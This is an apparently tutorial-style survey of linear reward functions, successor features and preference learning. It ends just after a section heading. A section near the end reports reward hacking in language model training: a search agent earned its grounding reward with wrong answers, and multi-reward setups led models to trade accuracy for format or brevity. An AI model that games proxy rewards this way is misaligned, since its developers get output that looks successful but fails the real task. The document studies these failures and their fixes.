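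To tell them apart, we have to invent new trips. For example, we could ask whether the user would rather have 2 units of food and no water, or 1 unit of food and 4 of water. The two trips are worth the same at x = 0.8, so the answer shows whether the user's x is above or below 0.8.

In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues chose such questions by synthesizing pairs of trajectories and looking for a pair whose answer should eliminate a large part of the remaining weight space, which they estimated by sampling. Shi and Knox calculate the question directly. They find a central point in the region of weights that are still possible, then construct two hypothetical outcomes that have equal reward under those weights, so that either answer removes a large share of the region. With *n* features, an error tolerance of ε and an initial region of radius R, the number of questions grows at most in proportion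 to n log(nR/ε). They report no experiments.

Every question splits the region of weights that earlier answers left open, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also prevents the method from detecting that the user's preferences aren't linear. Suppose the user wants at least 3 units of each good and therefore chooses C over A. The method then restricts *x* to values below 0.4. All of these values rank B above C, so the method never asks the user to compare B and C, even though the user would choose C. For the same reason, one careless answer can permanently rule out the true weights.

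Some weights also matter more than others for what the agent should do. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, take this into account for a different type of question. Their agent has a fixed record of transitions without rewards, and it can ask for the numerical reward of only a few of them. For a linear reward, they measure the uncertainty about a step with features φ by

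u² = φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, where Λ = λI + Σφᵢφᵢᵀ

The sum is over the steps that already have reward labels, and λ is a constant. If λ = 1 and the three labeled steps each yielded one unit of food, u² is 1/4 for another such step and 1 for a step that yields one unit of water.

The SURE method scores each candidate by multiplying an uncertainty factor, u²/(1 + u²), by a measure of relevance. The relevance comes mainly from successor features, which show whether the step tends to lead to transitions the agent currently values highly. In the example, the uncertainty factor is 0.2 for the food step and 0.5 for the water step, so the agent would ask about water unless the food step were more than 2.5 times as relevant.

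In a large simulated maze, SURE needed labels for 0.15% of states to reach 95% of the return achieved with every label. The next-best method needed 0.64%, selecting by uncertainty alone needed 2.79%, and random selection needed 2.88%. In a simulated running task, SURE needed 0.71%, compared with 2.49% for uncertainty alone and 7.06% for random selection. However, the labels were the simulators' own rewards, and people would probably find it harder to score a single step than to compare two trajectories.

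### Features from many people, weights from one

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, language model developers often ask people to choose between two responses, and they usually fit one reward function to everyone's choices. If 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, no single response can satisfy more than 51% of them, but a system that knew each user's preference could satisfy everyone.

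Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a reward-feature model for this purpose. The reward that user *h* assigns to response *y* after prompt *x* is

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y)·w_h

A neural network computes the features φ, which are the same for all users, but each user has their own weights. During training, the developers fit the network and every rater's weights together, using comparisons labelled with anonymous rater IDs. For a new user, they freeze the network and fit only that user's weights by logistic regression. Nobody has to name the features or explain their choices.

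The researchers also analysed how many raters such a model needs. For a fixed model, *m* raters and *n* comparisons from each, the gap between its average error on the training data and on the whole population is, with probability 1 − δ and when *m* is large, at most about

√(2 ln(2/δ) × (V_within/n + V_between)/m)

Here V_within is the variance of the error across one rater's comparisons, and V_between is the variance of the average error across raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the V_within term. If the two variances are equal, the bound for 1,000 raters who make one comparison each is less than half the bound for 100 raters who make ten each.

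To test the model, Barreto and colleagues used about 61,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset and created artificial raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as a response's length or its number of adverbs. The reward-feature model started from a small language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, and learned its own features from the raters' choices. The researchers then adapted it to 500 users who had not contributed to training.

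With 10 comparisons per new user and 32 learned features, the model predicted around 70% of the users' choices on new examples. Its rivals were:

- an ordinary reward model that ignored differences between users;
- the same ordinary model with its last layer refitted to each user, which did no better;
- nonlinear networks, which did poorly, probably because they had too many parameters to fit from 10 comparisons;
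- Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which saw the 10 comparisons in their prompts and predicted no better than chance. More recent language models might do better.

The refitted model is the most informative of these. It also used a weighted sum, but its features came from training on everyone's pooled answers. Those features apparently left out much of what distinguished one user from another, and new weights could not restore that information.

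With 30 comparisons per user, the reward-feature model adapted well, and further comparisons helped only slightly. It also selected the best of up to 40 responses for each user. Users preferred its selections to the ordinary reward model's more often than the reverse, and its advantage grew with the number of responses available. The fitted weights could in principle be used directly in GPI, but the researchers did not test this.

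These artificial users were linear by construction, so the results don't show whether real preferences are linear. In a more realistic test, 8 or 10 existing reward models, each trained on human preferences, stood in for users. The researchers kept only examples on which at least three of these reward models disagreed with the majority. They held out one reward model at a time and used 50 comparisons to adapt to its preferences. The reward-feature model matched or significantly beat the ordinary and refitted models in most cases. None of the experiments adapted a model to an individual person.

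### Three answers that no weights can explain

Consider again the user who wants at least 3 units of food and 3 of water on every trip. This user prefers trip C to trips A and B, but would still rather have the food from trip A than nothing. If w₁ is the weight on food and w₂ the weight on water, the answers require the following:

| Answer | Difference in totals (food, water) | Condition on the weights |
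|---|---|---|
| C over A | (−6, 4) | w₂ > 1.5w₁ |
| C over B | (4, −6) | w₁ > 1.5w₂ |
| A over D | (10, 0) | w₁ > 0 |

Combining the first two conditions gives w₁ > 1.5w₂ > 2.25w₁, which is possible only if w₁ is negative. The third condition requires w₁ to be positive, so no weight vector fits all three answers. Without the third answer, weights of (−1, −1) would fit, because C brings back fewer units in total (8) than A or B (10 each).

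We can check this in one line by adding three copies of the first difference, two of the second and one of the third:

3(−6, 4) + 2(4, −6) + (10, 0) = (0, 0)

If some *w* agreed with every answer, its dot product with each difference would be positive, and so would its dot product with the sum. But the sum is zero, so no such *w* exists. Paul Gordan proved in 1873 that a combination like this exists whenever no weights fit a finite set of strict preferences, and a computer can search for one by linear programming.

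The user's three answers are consistent, since ranking the trips C, A, B, D agrees with all of them. A Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each trip could fit that ranking as closely as we like. The contradiction arises only because we required the scores to be weighted sums of food and water.

A linear model fitted to these answers still returns weights, about 0.13 for food and 0.04 for water. It assigns a 35% probability to the user's choice of C over A, 57% to C over B, and 78% to A over D. A forager with these weights would take trip A. If we add the answer that B is better than D, both weights become 0.2, and the model assigns only 40% to each of the user's choices of C. Asking the same questions a thousand times would produce the same weights if the user kept giving the same answers.

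### Detecting a missing feature

People make mistakes, and a few mistakes can also produce answers that no weights fit. Repeating questions helps separate the two explanations. Someone who is unsure should sometimes change their answer, but this user chooses C over A every time. Under the fitted model, the chance of choosing C over A ten times in a row is about 1 in 35,000.

Another test is to shift both options by the same amount. A linear user's answer depends only on the difference between the totals, so someone who prefers (4, 4) to (10, 0) should also prefer (14, 14) to (20, 10). Both of the larger trips meet our user's request, so our user no longer has a reason to give up 6 units of food for 4 of water. If the answer changes reliably, a weighted sum of food and water can't fully describe the user's preferences.

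An agent can also measure how well its best weights explain the input people give it. Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed this for robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections. If no weights explain a correction well, the robot treats it as weak evidence about the weights, since the person may care about something the robot has no feature for. This limits how far such a correction can mislead the robot, but it doesn't identify the missing feature.

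The designer can use the pattern of errors to guess which feature is missing. Here, the model undervalues the only trip that brings back both goods, which suggests adding a feature for having both, such as the product of food and water. But we can't determine the right feature from the four trips, because many such features would give the same ranking.

### Adding weights from two sources

Sometimes a designer has two estimates of the weights, perhaps one from demonstrations and one from comparisons. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) shows that if the designer adds them, an agent optimizing the sum can miss a feature that it would have obtained by optimizing either estimate alone.

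Suppose the forager can also collect firewood. An orchard trip yields 10 units of food and 1 of firewood, a spring trip yields 10 units of water and 1 of firewood, and a valley trip yields 8 units each of food and water but no firewood. With weights of (1, 0, 0) on food, water and firewood, the forager takes the orchard trip, and with (0, 1, 0) the spring trip, so it gets firewood either way. With the sum of those weights, (1, 1, 0), the valley trip scores 16 and the other two score 10 each, so the forager takes the valley trip and gets no firewood.

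Neither source put any weight on firewood. But a designer who tried each set of weights would have seen firewood come back every time and had no reason to add a weight for it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore combine behaviours instead of weights. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates an agent that follows one source on some runs and the other source on the rest. It then uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find weights that reproduce the average features of those runs. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of candidate weights. Following any candidate is guaranteed to earn at least as much as following the worse of the two sources, whatever the true weights are.

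This guarantee applies only in the environment where the runs were simulated. Weights of (−1, −1, 0) also rank the valley trip last, and so reproduce the choice between the orchard and the spring. But in an environment where the forager could stay at home, those weights would lead it to do so.

The method also assumes that the right behaviour lies between those of the two sources. In a small simulated kitchen, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. An agent that used the method turned its flour into dough, which keeps cake and toast possible but rules out pasta. This is sensible if one of the sources is right, but a mistake if both exaggerated their favourite and the user wants pasta. A variant that takes each feature's weight from either source kept the flour, but it would also do so when the sources were right to rule out pasta.

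### Preparing for the worst weights

A designer with only one set of doubtful weights can look for a policy that does reasonably well under many alternatives. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the available reward, the proxy, has a correlation of *r* with the true reward on the steps that a trusted reference policy takes. On other steps the two can differ in any way. An agent that maximizes the proxy may choose steps where they differ and so score well on the proxy but badly on the true reward, which is one form of reward hacking.

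Their agent maximizes its return under the worst reward that has the assumed correlation. After rescaling so that rewards have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, this worst-case return is

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the average proxy reward and χ² measures how far the agent's visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's. Suppose a policy has P = 1 and χ² = 5. Its worst-case return is 0.03 if r = 0.9 and −1.23 if r = 0.5. The reference policy gets 0, so the new policy is hardly worth the risk in the first case and clearly not in the second.

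This set of possible rewards includes some very implausible ones. A linear version considers only non-negative weighted sums of known features that have the right correlation. Liu and colleagues compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy, in simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy. In each, the true reward included a feature missing from the proxy, such as the political cost of restrictions:

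| Simulation and method | True reward | Worst weights on the proxy's features | Worst weights on the true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, ORPO | 16.91 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| Traffic, linear version | 16.46 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic, ORPO | −1.04 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Pandemic, linear version | 3.65 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

The linear version did better in every worst case, as we would expect, since it optimizes for them. More surprisingly, it also earned a much higher true reward in the pandemic simulation, where ORPO did worse than the reference policy. Part of this gain came from estimating χ² more carefully, since ORPO with the same improvement reached 1.18. The linear version loses much of its protection when the true reward depends on a feature outside its feature set (last column).

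The designer also has to guess *r*. Liu and colleagues found that moderate values, around 0.3 to 0.4, worked best across a range of conditions in two of their simulations. Caution can lower the true reward, too. A language model they trained with the general version of their method scored 5.38, compared with 8.30 for ORPO.

If the forager knows only that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, planning for the worst weights can even lead it to choose trip C. Trip A is worth 0 if all the weight is on water, and B is worth 0 if it is all on food. Trip C is worth 4 whatever the weights, so it is the safest single trip. But if the forager can mix trips, as in Syed and Schapire's game, an equal mix of A and B is safer than C.

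## And, or, not: what a weighted sum can say about a single moment

No weights fit the answers of the user who wanted both food and water on every trip. To see why, we can shrink the problem to a single step with two yes/no features. Let x₁ be 1 if the step yields food and 0 otherwise, and define x₂ the same way for water. We also allow a constant *b*, so the reward is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

### A test for weighted sums

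A step can yield neither good, food only, water only or both. The weighted sum gives these outcomes rewards of b, w₁ + b, w₂ + b and w₁ + w₂ + b. The rewards for "both" and "neither" add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the rewards for "food only" and "water only". Any reward *f* that equals a weighted sum must therefore satisfy

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0

Conversely, if *f* passes the test, then b = f(0,0), w₁ = f(1,0) − b and w₂ = f(0,1) − b reproduce it exactly. The test requires water to add the same amount to the reward whether or not the forager also gets food.

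| Goal | Neither | Food only | Water only | Both | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food or water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Food and water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one of them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Food but not water | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| No water | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 16 ways to fill in a row with zeros and ones, only six pass. Two of these are constant and the other four depend on a single feature, so every yes/no goal that depends on both features fails.

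The test result also gives a minimum error for the best approximation, because any weighted sum must be off by at least a quarter of the result's magnitude on some outcome. For "food and water", the best weighted sum is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25, which is off by 0.25 on all four outcomes. For "exactly one", the best is a constant 0.5, which ignores both features.

A single artificial neuron can compute "and" and "or" from a weighted sum because it applies a threshold to the sum. A reinforcement learning agent maximizes the expected sum itself, so an outcome that scores 2 counts for twice as much as one that scores 1.

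### When the wrong reward gives the right behaviour

A weighted sum can differ from the intended reward and still lead to the best action. Suppose the forager chooses among outcomes that are certain and carry no penalty. With weights (1, 1), it takes both goods if it can, which satisfies both "and" and "or". If it can get only one, it takes that one, which satisfies "or", and no available outcome would satisfy "and".

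Even in this easy setting, no single set of weights works for "exactly one" in every situation. The weight on water would have to be positive to rank water above nothing, and negative to rank food alone above food with water.

"Or" also fails when fetching an item carries a penalty. Suppose the forager already has food, and the penalty for fetching water is 0.5. The goal is already met, so fetching the water would lower the true score from 1 to 0.5. But the score under weights (1, 1) would rise from 1 to 1.5, so the forager would fetch the water. Lowering both weights to 0.4 would prevent this, but then a forager with nothing would not fetch its first item if the penalty were 0.6, even though the item is worth 1 to the user. Weights of (1, 0) would avoid both mistakes as long as food is available, but the forager would ignore water when there is no food.

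A weighted sum can fail to represent "and" when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the forager can have only food for certain, only water for certain, or a 40% chance of both. With weights (1, 1), either sure item is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.8, so the forager takes a sure item. But if the goal is to have both, a sure item is worth 0 and the gamble is worth 0.4, so the forager should gamble.

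Other weights don't help. The gamble is worth 0.4(w₁ + w₂), which would have to exceed each of w₁ and w₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0.8(w₁ + w₂) > w₁ + w₂, so w₁ + w₂ would have to be negative, and the forager would then prefer nothing to the gamble. The problem gets worse with more requirements. With ten requirements and equal weights, the agent prefers meeting nine for certain to an 89% chance of meeting all ten.

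More generally, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on expected utility implies that two rewards rank all gambles identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Multiplying a reward by a positive number can't turn a failed test into a pass, and an added constant cancels out. So if the agent may face any gamble over the four outcomes, every weighted sum will sometimes lead it to a different choice than a goal that fails the test would.

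*The Option Keyboard: Combining Skills in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) says that with non-negative weights on yes/no features, GPI implements "something in between the AND and the OR", because each feature earns reward alone but the features earn more together. The paper adds that GPI cannot implement a strict "and", which would give reward only when every feature equals 1.

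### Two meanings of "not"

A negative weight on a feature penalizes it, so the agent learns to avoid it. In an example from Barreto and colleagues, one feature rewards walking and another rewards grasping an object, so weights of (1, −1) produce walking that avoids grasping. In one version of their foraging grid world, one nutrient was always good and the other always bad. A controller that could only seek one nutrient or the other did poorly because it could not avoid the bad nutrient on its way to the good one. Of the combinations they tried adding, only (1, −1) improved its performance.

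In that environment, the weights (1, −1) matched the true reward. They do not match the goal "food but not water", because they give water alone a reward of −1 instead of 0. An even chance of food alone or water alone is worth 0.5 under the goal but 0 under these weights, so a forager using them would have no reason to prefer that chance to staying at home.

Even for a single feature, a negative weight differs from logical negation. A weight of −1 gives −x, which is 0 without water and −1 with it. Logical "not x" is 1 − x, which is 1 without water and 0 with it. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) calls the sign flip a "NOT gate", so "not" can refer to either reward.

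To express 1 − x, the designer needs a constant feature that equals 1 at every step. Its successor feature is the expected discounted number of steps remaining. If all episodes have the same length, or if none end, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it has no effect on behaviour.

But the difference between −x and 1 − x matters if the agent can end the episode. Suppose the forager can stay at home, which ends the episode immediately, or take a ten-step trip on which it gets water twice. Without discounting, the trip is worth −2 under the negative weight, −x, and 8 under logical negation, 1 − x. Staying at home is worth 0 under both, so the forager stays at home under −x and takes the trip under 1 − x. The user has to decide whether "no water" means that water is bad or that every step without water is good.

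### Thresholds on one feature

Any reward that depends on a single yes/no feature can be written as a weighted sum of that feature and a constant, but this isn't always possible when the feature is an amount. Suppose the user wants at least 3 units of food in a step, so the reward g(x) is 1 if the amount *x* is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of *x* and a constant is a straight line, so it would satisfy g(4) − 2g(2) + g(0) = 0, but here the left side is 1.

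The behaviour can differ as well. Suppose the forager can choose between 2 units for certain and a 40% chance of 4. Any positive weight on food makes it take the sure 2 units, because the gamble averages only 1.6. But 2 units are worthless to this user, who would be better off with the gamble. A negative weight would reverse the forager's choice, but would also make it prefer no food at all.

The designer can fix this by adding a yes/no feature for "at least 3 units in this step". A reward with several levels needs one such feature per level, and at the extreme the designer could add one per state, as in the successor representation. But the 3-unit feature covers only a single step, so it would always be 0 on a trip with four steps of one unit each.

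The threshold can also apply to what the agent already has. In one scenario from Barreto and colleagues, picking up a nutrient earns positive reward until the agent holds 5 units, and negative reward after that. No fixed weight on the nutrient can express this. But we could use two features, one with a positive weight for the nutrient picked up while the agent holds less than 5 units, and one with a negative weight for the nutrient picked up otherwise. Each feature is the amount picked up multiplied by a yes/no feature of the current state.

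### Adding products

Multiplication also fixes "and" and "or". The product x₁x₂ equals 1 only when the step yields both goods, so if we add it to the features, the goals that failed become exact weighted sums:

- x₁ and x₂ = x₁x₂
- x₁ or x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂
- exactly one = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂
- x₁ but not x₂ = x₁ − x₁x₂

The result of the test is the weight the goal needs on the product. Under the "or" formula, a second item adds 1 − 1 = 0, so the forager no longer gives up 0.5 to get it. Under the "and" formula, a guaranteed single item is worth 0 and the 40% chance of both is worth 0.4, as intended. A weighted sum of a constant, the two original features and their product can express all 16 yes/no goals, and any other reward that depends only on x₁ and x₂.

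The agent has to learn successor features for the product of the food and water features separately, because it can't recover them from the separate totals for food and water. Suppose one policy gets food and water together on every second step, and another alternates between them. Over 100 steps, both policies collect 50 units of each, but the first gets both at once on 50 steps and the second never does.

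The number of products also grows quickly. Each feature can be in a product or not, so *k* features have 2^k products, counting the constant and the features themselves. That is 1,024 products for 10 features and about a million for 20, each with its own weight and successor feature. Using only pairs reduces the number to 45 for 10 features, but pairs can't express a goal that requires three features at once.

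Being ready for every possible yes/no goal requires all 2^k products, but a designer who knows the goal in advance doesn't need them all. "All ten" is a single product. "At least one of ten" expands into 1,023 products, but the designer can compute it directly and add it as one feature.

### Summed rewards in language model training

Developers often train language models on sums of several rewards. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives more details about the model that learned to get its grounding reward with wrong answers, which was a search agent built to answer questions.

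By the author's account, the share of held-out questions the model answered exactly right fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, while its training score had climbed to about 0.50. Training collapsed around step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum response length in case answers were being cut off, but training collapsed again.

The fix was to multiply the other terms by a function of correctness. If *F* is the correctness score, from 0 to 1, *A* is the grounding bonus minus the penalties for wasteful or malformed searches, and σ is the logistic function, the new reward is

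F + F·σ(F)·A

The multiplier F·σ(F) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-correct one and 0.73 for a correct one. Grounding now earns nothing in a wrong answer, but the penalties also disappear. A wrong answer after twenty searches therefore scores the same as a wrong answer after one. Verma warns that if nearly every answer is wrong, the multiplier removes almost all the signal about the model's behaviour.

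We should treat this account with some caution. In a later comparison, a run without the multiplier got worse but did not collapse, so the sum may not have been the only cause of the earlier collapse. Verma reports average scores of 30.8% and 23.1% from two evaluations of the same final model, each with 500 questions per dataset, and does not resolve the discrepancy.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern when they trained models on mathematics problems. They gave equal weight to accuracy, format and length, so a correct answer in the wrong format could score the same as a wrong answer in the right format. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

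Their remedy keeps the sum but changes its weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. For one model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights, and 60.7% after training with changing weights. So some of the damage came from the choice of weights rather than the use of a sum. However, format compliance was lower with changing weights, at 70.2% compared with 94.4% with equal weights.

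Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied two yes/no rewards, a setting closer to the truth tables above. In one of their theoretical examples, a model can aim for a short answer or a correct one. Aiming for a short answer always gives a short answer, which is correct 10% of the time. Aiming for a correct answer gives a correct answer 91% of the time and a short one 10% of the time. The two rewards sum to 1.1 on average for the first strategy and 1.01 for the second, so maximizing the sum means choosing the strategy that is usually wrong.

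An exact "or" reward would favour the same strategy, by 1 to 0.91. Li and colleagues prove that training in their simplified model ends up with the easier behaviour under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for meeting just one. The problem in this example therefore comes from treating the two rewards equally, and doubling the weight on correctness would make the better strategy score higher.

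In practice, changing the weights did not reliably work. On one model, every weight tested on an unwanted second reward, from 0.1 to 0.5, eventually led to almost total failure on the real task, though a weight of 0.1 was safe on a larger model. Small weights can fail partly because GRPO, the training method, compares several responses to the same prompt and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. With a weight of 0.1, if none of the responses is correct, the only rewards are 0 and 0.1, and after rescaling, the 0.1 counts as much as a 1 would.

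Their own method uses a product. With x₁ for correct and x₂ for short, the reward is

(x₁ + λx₁x₂)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. They compared this with other rewards on a 4-billion-parameter model, counting answers of fewer than 200 tokens as short:

| Reward | Problems solved in four attempts | Average length (tokens) | Responses both correct and short |
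|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Strict "and" | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Correctness plus product | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

The strict "and", which rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, produced fewer such answers than a reward that also gave partial credit for long correct ones. Under the strict "and", the model learned to give a bare guess of about nine tokens, which was right about a fifth of the time. A likely reason is that long correct solutions got no reward, so training did not encourage the model to solve the problems first and shorten its solutions later.

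## Richer features and arbitrary functions of features

Adding the product of food and water as a feature let a weighted sum express "and". The same method works for any reward that depends only on the current step, because whether a reward is linear depends on the list of features. Adding one more feature can therefore answer each of the earlier counterexamples.

The extreme case is the successor representation. It has one indicator feature per state, so every state-based reward is linear in the features, and each weight is the reward for that state. Designers rarely need this many features. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car crash, where the risk of injury rises nonlinearly with the force of the impact. A designer can compute that risk at each step, add it as a feature and give it a weight of 1.

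So indicator features can in principle express any goal about the current state, but they lose most of what made the weights useful. Suppose the forager lives on a grid of 100 cells, 25 of which contain an orchard with one unit of food. A single weight on a food feature sets how much food matters. To express the same goal with indicators, the user has to set 25 weights, and someone reading the list of 100 numbers would have to work out what the rewarded cells have in common.

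The agent also has more to learn with indicators. If it has a food feature and finds that one orchard gives a reward of 3, it can infer that the others do too, but with indicators it has to visit all 25. Indicators also put tasks farther apart. Raising the value of food by 1 moves the weight vector by 1 with the food feature and by √25 = 5 with indicators, so the GPI guarantee that depends on this distance becomes five times looser.

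Even indicators can't express a goal about totals accumulated over a trip, unless the state records those totals.

### Predicting how often each feature value occurs

A less extreme option is to have one indicator for each possible value of the feature list, instead of one for each state. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2023), in *Successor Feature Representations*, develop this idea. Where successor features predict the total amount of each feature, their method predicts how often each value will occur, with later occurrences discounted:

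ξ^π(s, a, φ) = Σₖ γᵏ P(φₖ = φ | s, a, π)

Here φₖ is the list of features *k* steps later. The agent can then evaluate the policy under any reward R that depends only on the features, by multiplying each value's reward by its discounted frequency:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_φ ξ^π(s, a, φ) R(φ)

For example, suppose the only feature is the amount of food collected in a step. The forager has two policies for a two-step trip. The steady policy collects 2 units on each step. The risky policy has an even chance of 4 units or nothing on each step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of steps is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, which gives the following:

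| | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| ξ for 2 units | 1.9 | 0 |
| ξ for 4 units | 0 | 0.95 |
| Successor feature (discounted food) | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Value if every unit earns 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Value if a step with at least 3 units earns 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Value if only the first 2 units in a step earn 1 each | 3.8 | 1.9 |

The successor feature is the same for both policies, so an agent that has only this number can't determine which policy is better under either of the last two rewards. With ξ, it can evaluate both policies exactly without further experience.

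The agent learns ξ much as it learns successor features. After a step with features φₜ, it updates the estimate for every possible value φ:

ξ(s, a, φ) ← (1 − α)ξ(s, a, φ) + α[1(φ = φₜ) + γξ(s₁, a₁, φ)]

The indicator 1(φ = φₜ) equals 1 for the feature value that occurred and 0 for the others, and a₁ is the best next action under the current task's reward. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda prove that the resulting action values converge to the optimal ones if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

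However, the theorem determines ξ only up to changes that leave the current task's values the same. For example, if 2 units and 4 units both earn a reward of 2, then ξ = (1.9, 0) and ξ = (0, 1.9) both give a value of 3.8. Under a new reward for at least 3 units, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.9. The researchers regard this ambiguity as harmless. It is harmless for the task the agent is training on, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee correct values on a new task. The problem may be small in practice, because once the policy stops changing, the update counts how often each value occurs.

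They also extend the GPI guarantee. If the estimates are exact and the closest old task's reward differs from the new one by at most 0.1 on average at any step, then with γ = 0.9 the loss is at most 2/(1 − 0.9) × 0.1 = 2. Unlike the guarantee for successor features, this one needs no extra term for how far the reward is from linear.

### Experiments with nonlinear rewards

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda tested the method in a four-room environment where each object was orange or blue and either a box or a triangle. Agents learned 300 tasks in sequence, with 20,000 steps on each. In one set of tasks, the reward for an object was a weighted sum of its properties. In the other set, each combination of colour and shape had its own random reward. The agent with successor features received the best linear approximation of these rewards.

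The new method earned the highest return on both sets. When the rewards were nearly linear, successor features did about as well, but with the most nonlinear rewards tested they earned less than half as much. The new method's advantage on linear tasks is harder to explain, since both methods can represent those exactly, but the researchers suggest that ξ is easier for their function approximator to learn. When agents had to learn the features themselves, the two methods did about equally well.

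One product feature, for "orange and a box", would have made all these tasks linear. The experiment therefore shows how a missing feature hurts performance, and a designer who knew which feature was missing could have added it.

This is harder with continuous features. In a second environment, the agent drove around for 200 steps and earned reward for keeping certain distances from three markers. The method divided each distance into 11 bins and again did best, while successor features did worse than learning every task from scratch. But each reward in this test was a sum of three functions, one for each distance, so 3 × 11 = 33 bins were enough. A reward that depended on all three distances jointly would have required 11³ = 1,331 bins, or about 26 billion with ten features.

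A newer version addresses unstable training. Temporal-difference methods usually treat the target of each update as fixed, although it depends on the same network that the update changes. Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026), in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, instead minimize the squared mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, taking into account how an update changes both. If the next state is random, this mismatch includes the noise in the target. Averaging the target over N sampled next states gives

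measured error = true Bellman error + V/N

where V is the variance of the target. Shrirao and colleagues prove that versions of their method that pick tasks at random converge to stationary points of this error, where small changes no longer reduce it. The proof assumes that the network's parameters stay bounded and that no two policies or actions tie in the limit. A stationary point can still be a poor solution.

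In a four-room task, the method had an average final return of 3.38, compared with 0.41 for the usual updates. It scored 71.71 on a simulated robot arm, where the usual updates scored 38.68, and it scored 24–39% higher than they did in three mazes. These averages come from only three training runs per method. The best results came from a version that trained on tasks in sequence, which the theorem doesn't cover, though the random-order versions came second and third everywhere. The robot arm and the mazes had linear rewards and used ordinary successor features, so those gains came from better training, not from handling nonlinear rewards.

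### Forward-backward representations

Indicators and ξ both require someone to choose the features or list their values. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced forward-backward representations to learn features directly from the environment's dynamics. The MORL-FB method described earlier is based on these representations.

The method starts from the discounted number of visits that a policy will make to each state s′ after taking action *a* in state *s*, written M(s, a, s′). With one number for every pair of starting point and destination, M is far too large to store in most environments. The method therefore approximates it by a product of two short lists of numbers:

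M^π_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. The forward network F summarizes where the agent is going, and the backward network B summarizes how a state can be reached. The vector *z* labels a policy, as in universal successor features approximators. The method works as follows:

1. Collect transitions without rewards.
2. Pick a random *z*, and define its policy as the one that takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z in each state.
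3. Train F and B so that their product satisfies the Bellman equation for visits under that policy. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many values of *z*.
4. When a user supplies a reward *r*, compute the task vector z_r = E[r(s)B(s)], as in MORL-FB.
5. Follow the policy labelled z_r.

To see why this works, suppose the approximation is exact. The value of an action under policy π_z is the number of visits to each state times the reward there:

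Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(s′)B(s′)r(s′) = F(s, a, z)·z_r

If we choose z = z_r, the policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r)·z_r, which is the action's value under the policy itself. Ordinary policy improvement therefore can't raise the policy's value, so the policy is optimal.

The user can send the agent to a target state by setting *z* to B(target). Subtracting a multiple of another state's B vector from *z* makes the agent avoid that state. In mazes, a robot-arm simulation and the video game Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier's agents reached targets while avoiding positions that the user forbade after training. When the user added the B vectors for two targets, the agent went to the nearer one.

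If the designer knows that rewards will depend only on certain features, B can take those features as its input instead of the full state. The agent can then handle rewards that are any function of those features, as with ξ, but without dividing the features into bins. In Ms. Pacman, the features were the player's two screen coordinates.

### What the task vector leaves out

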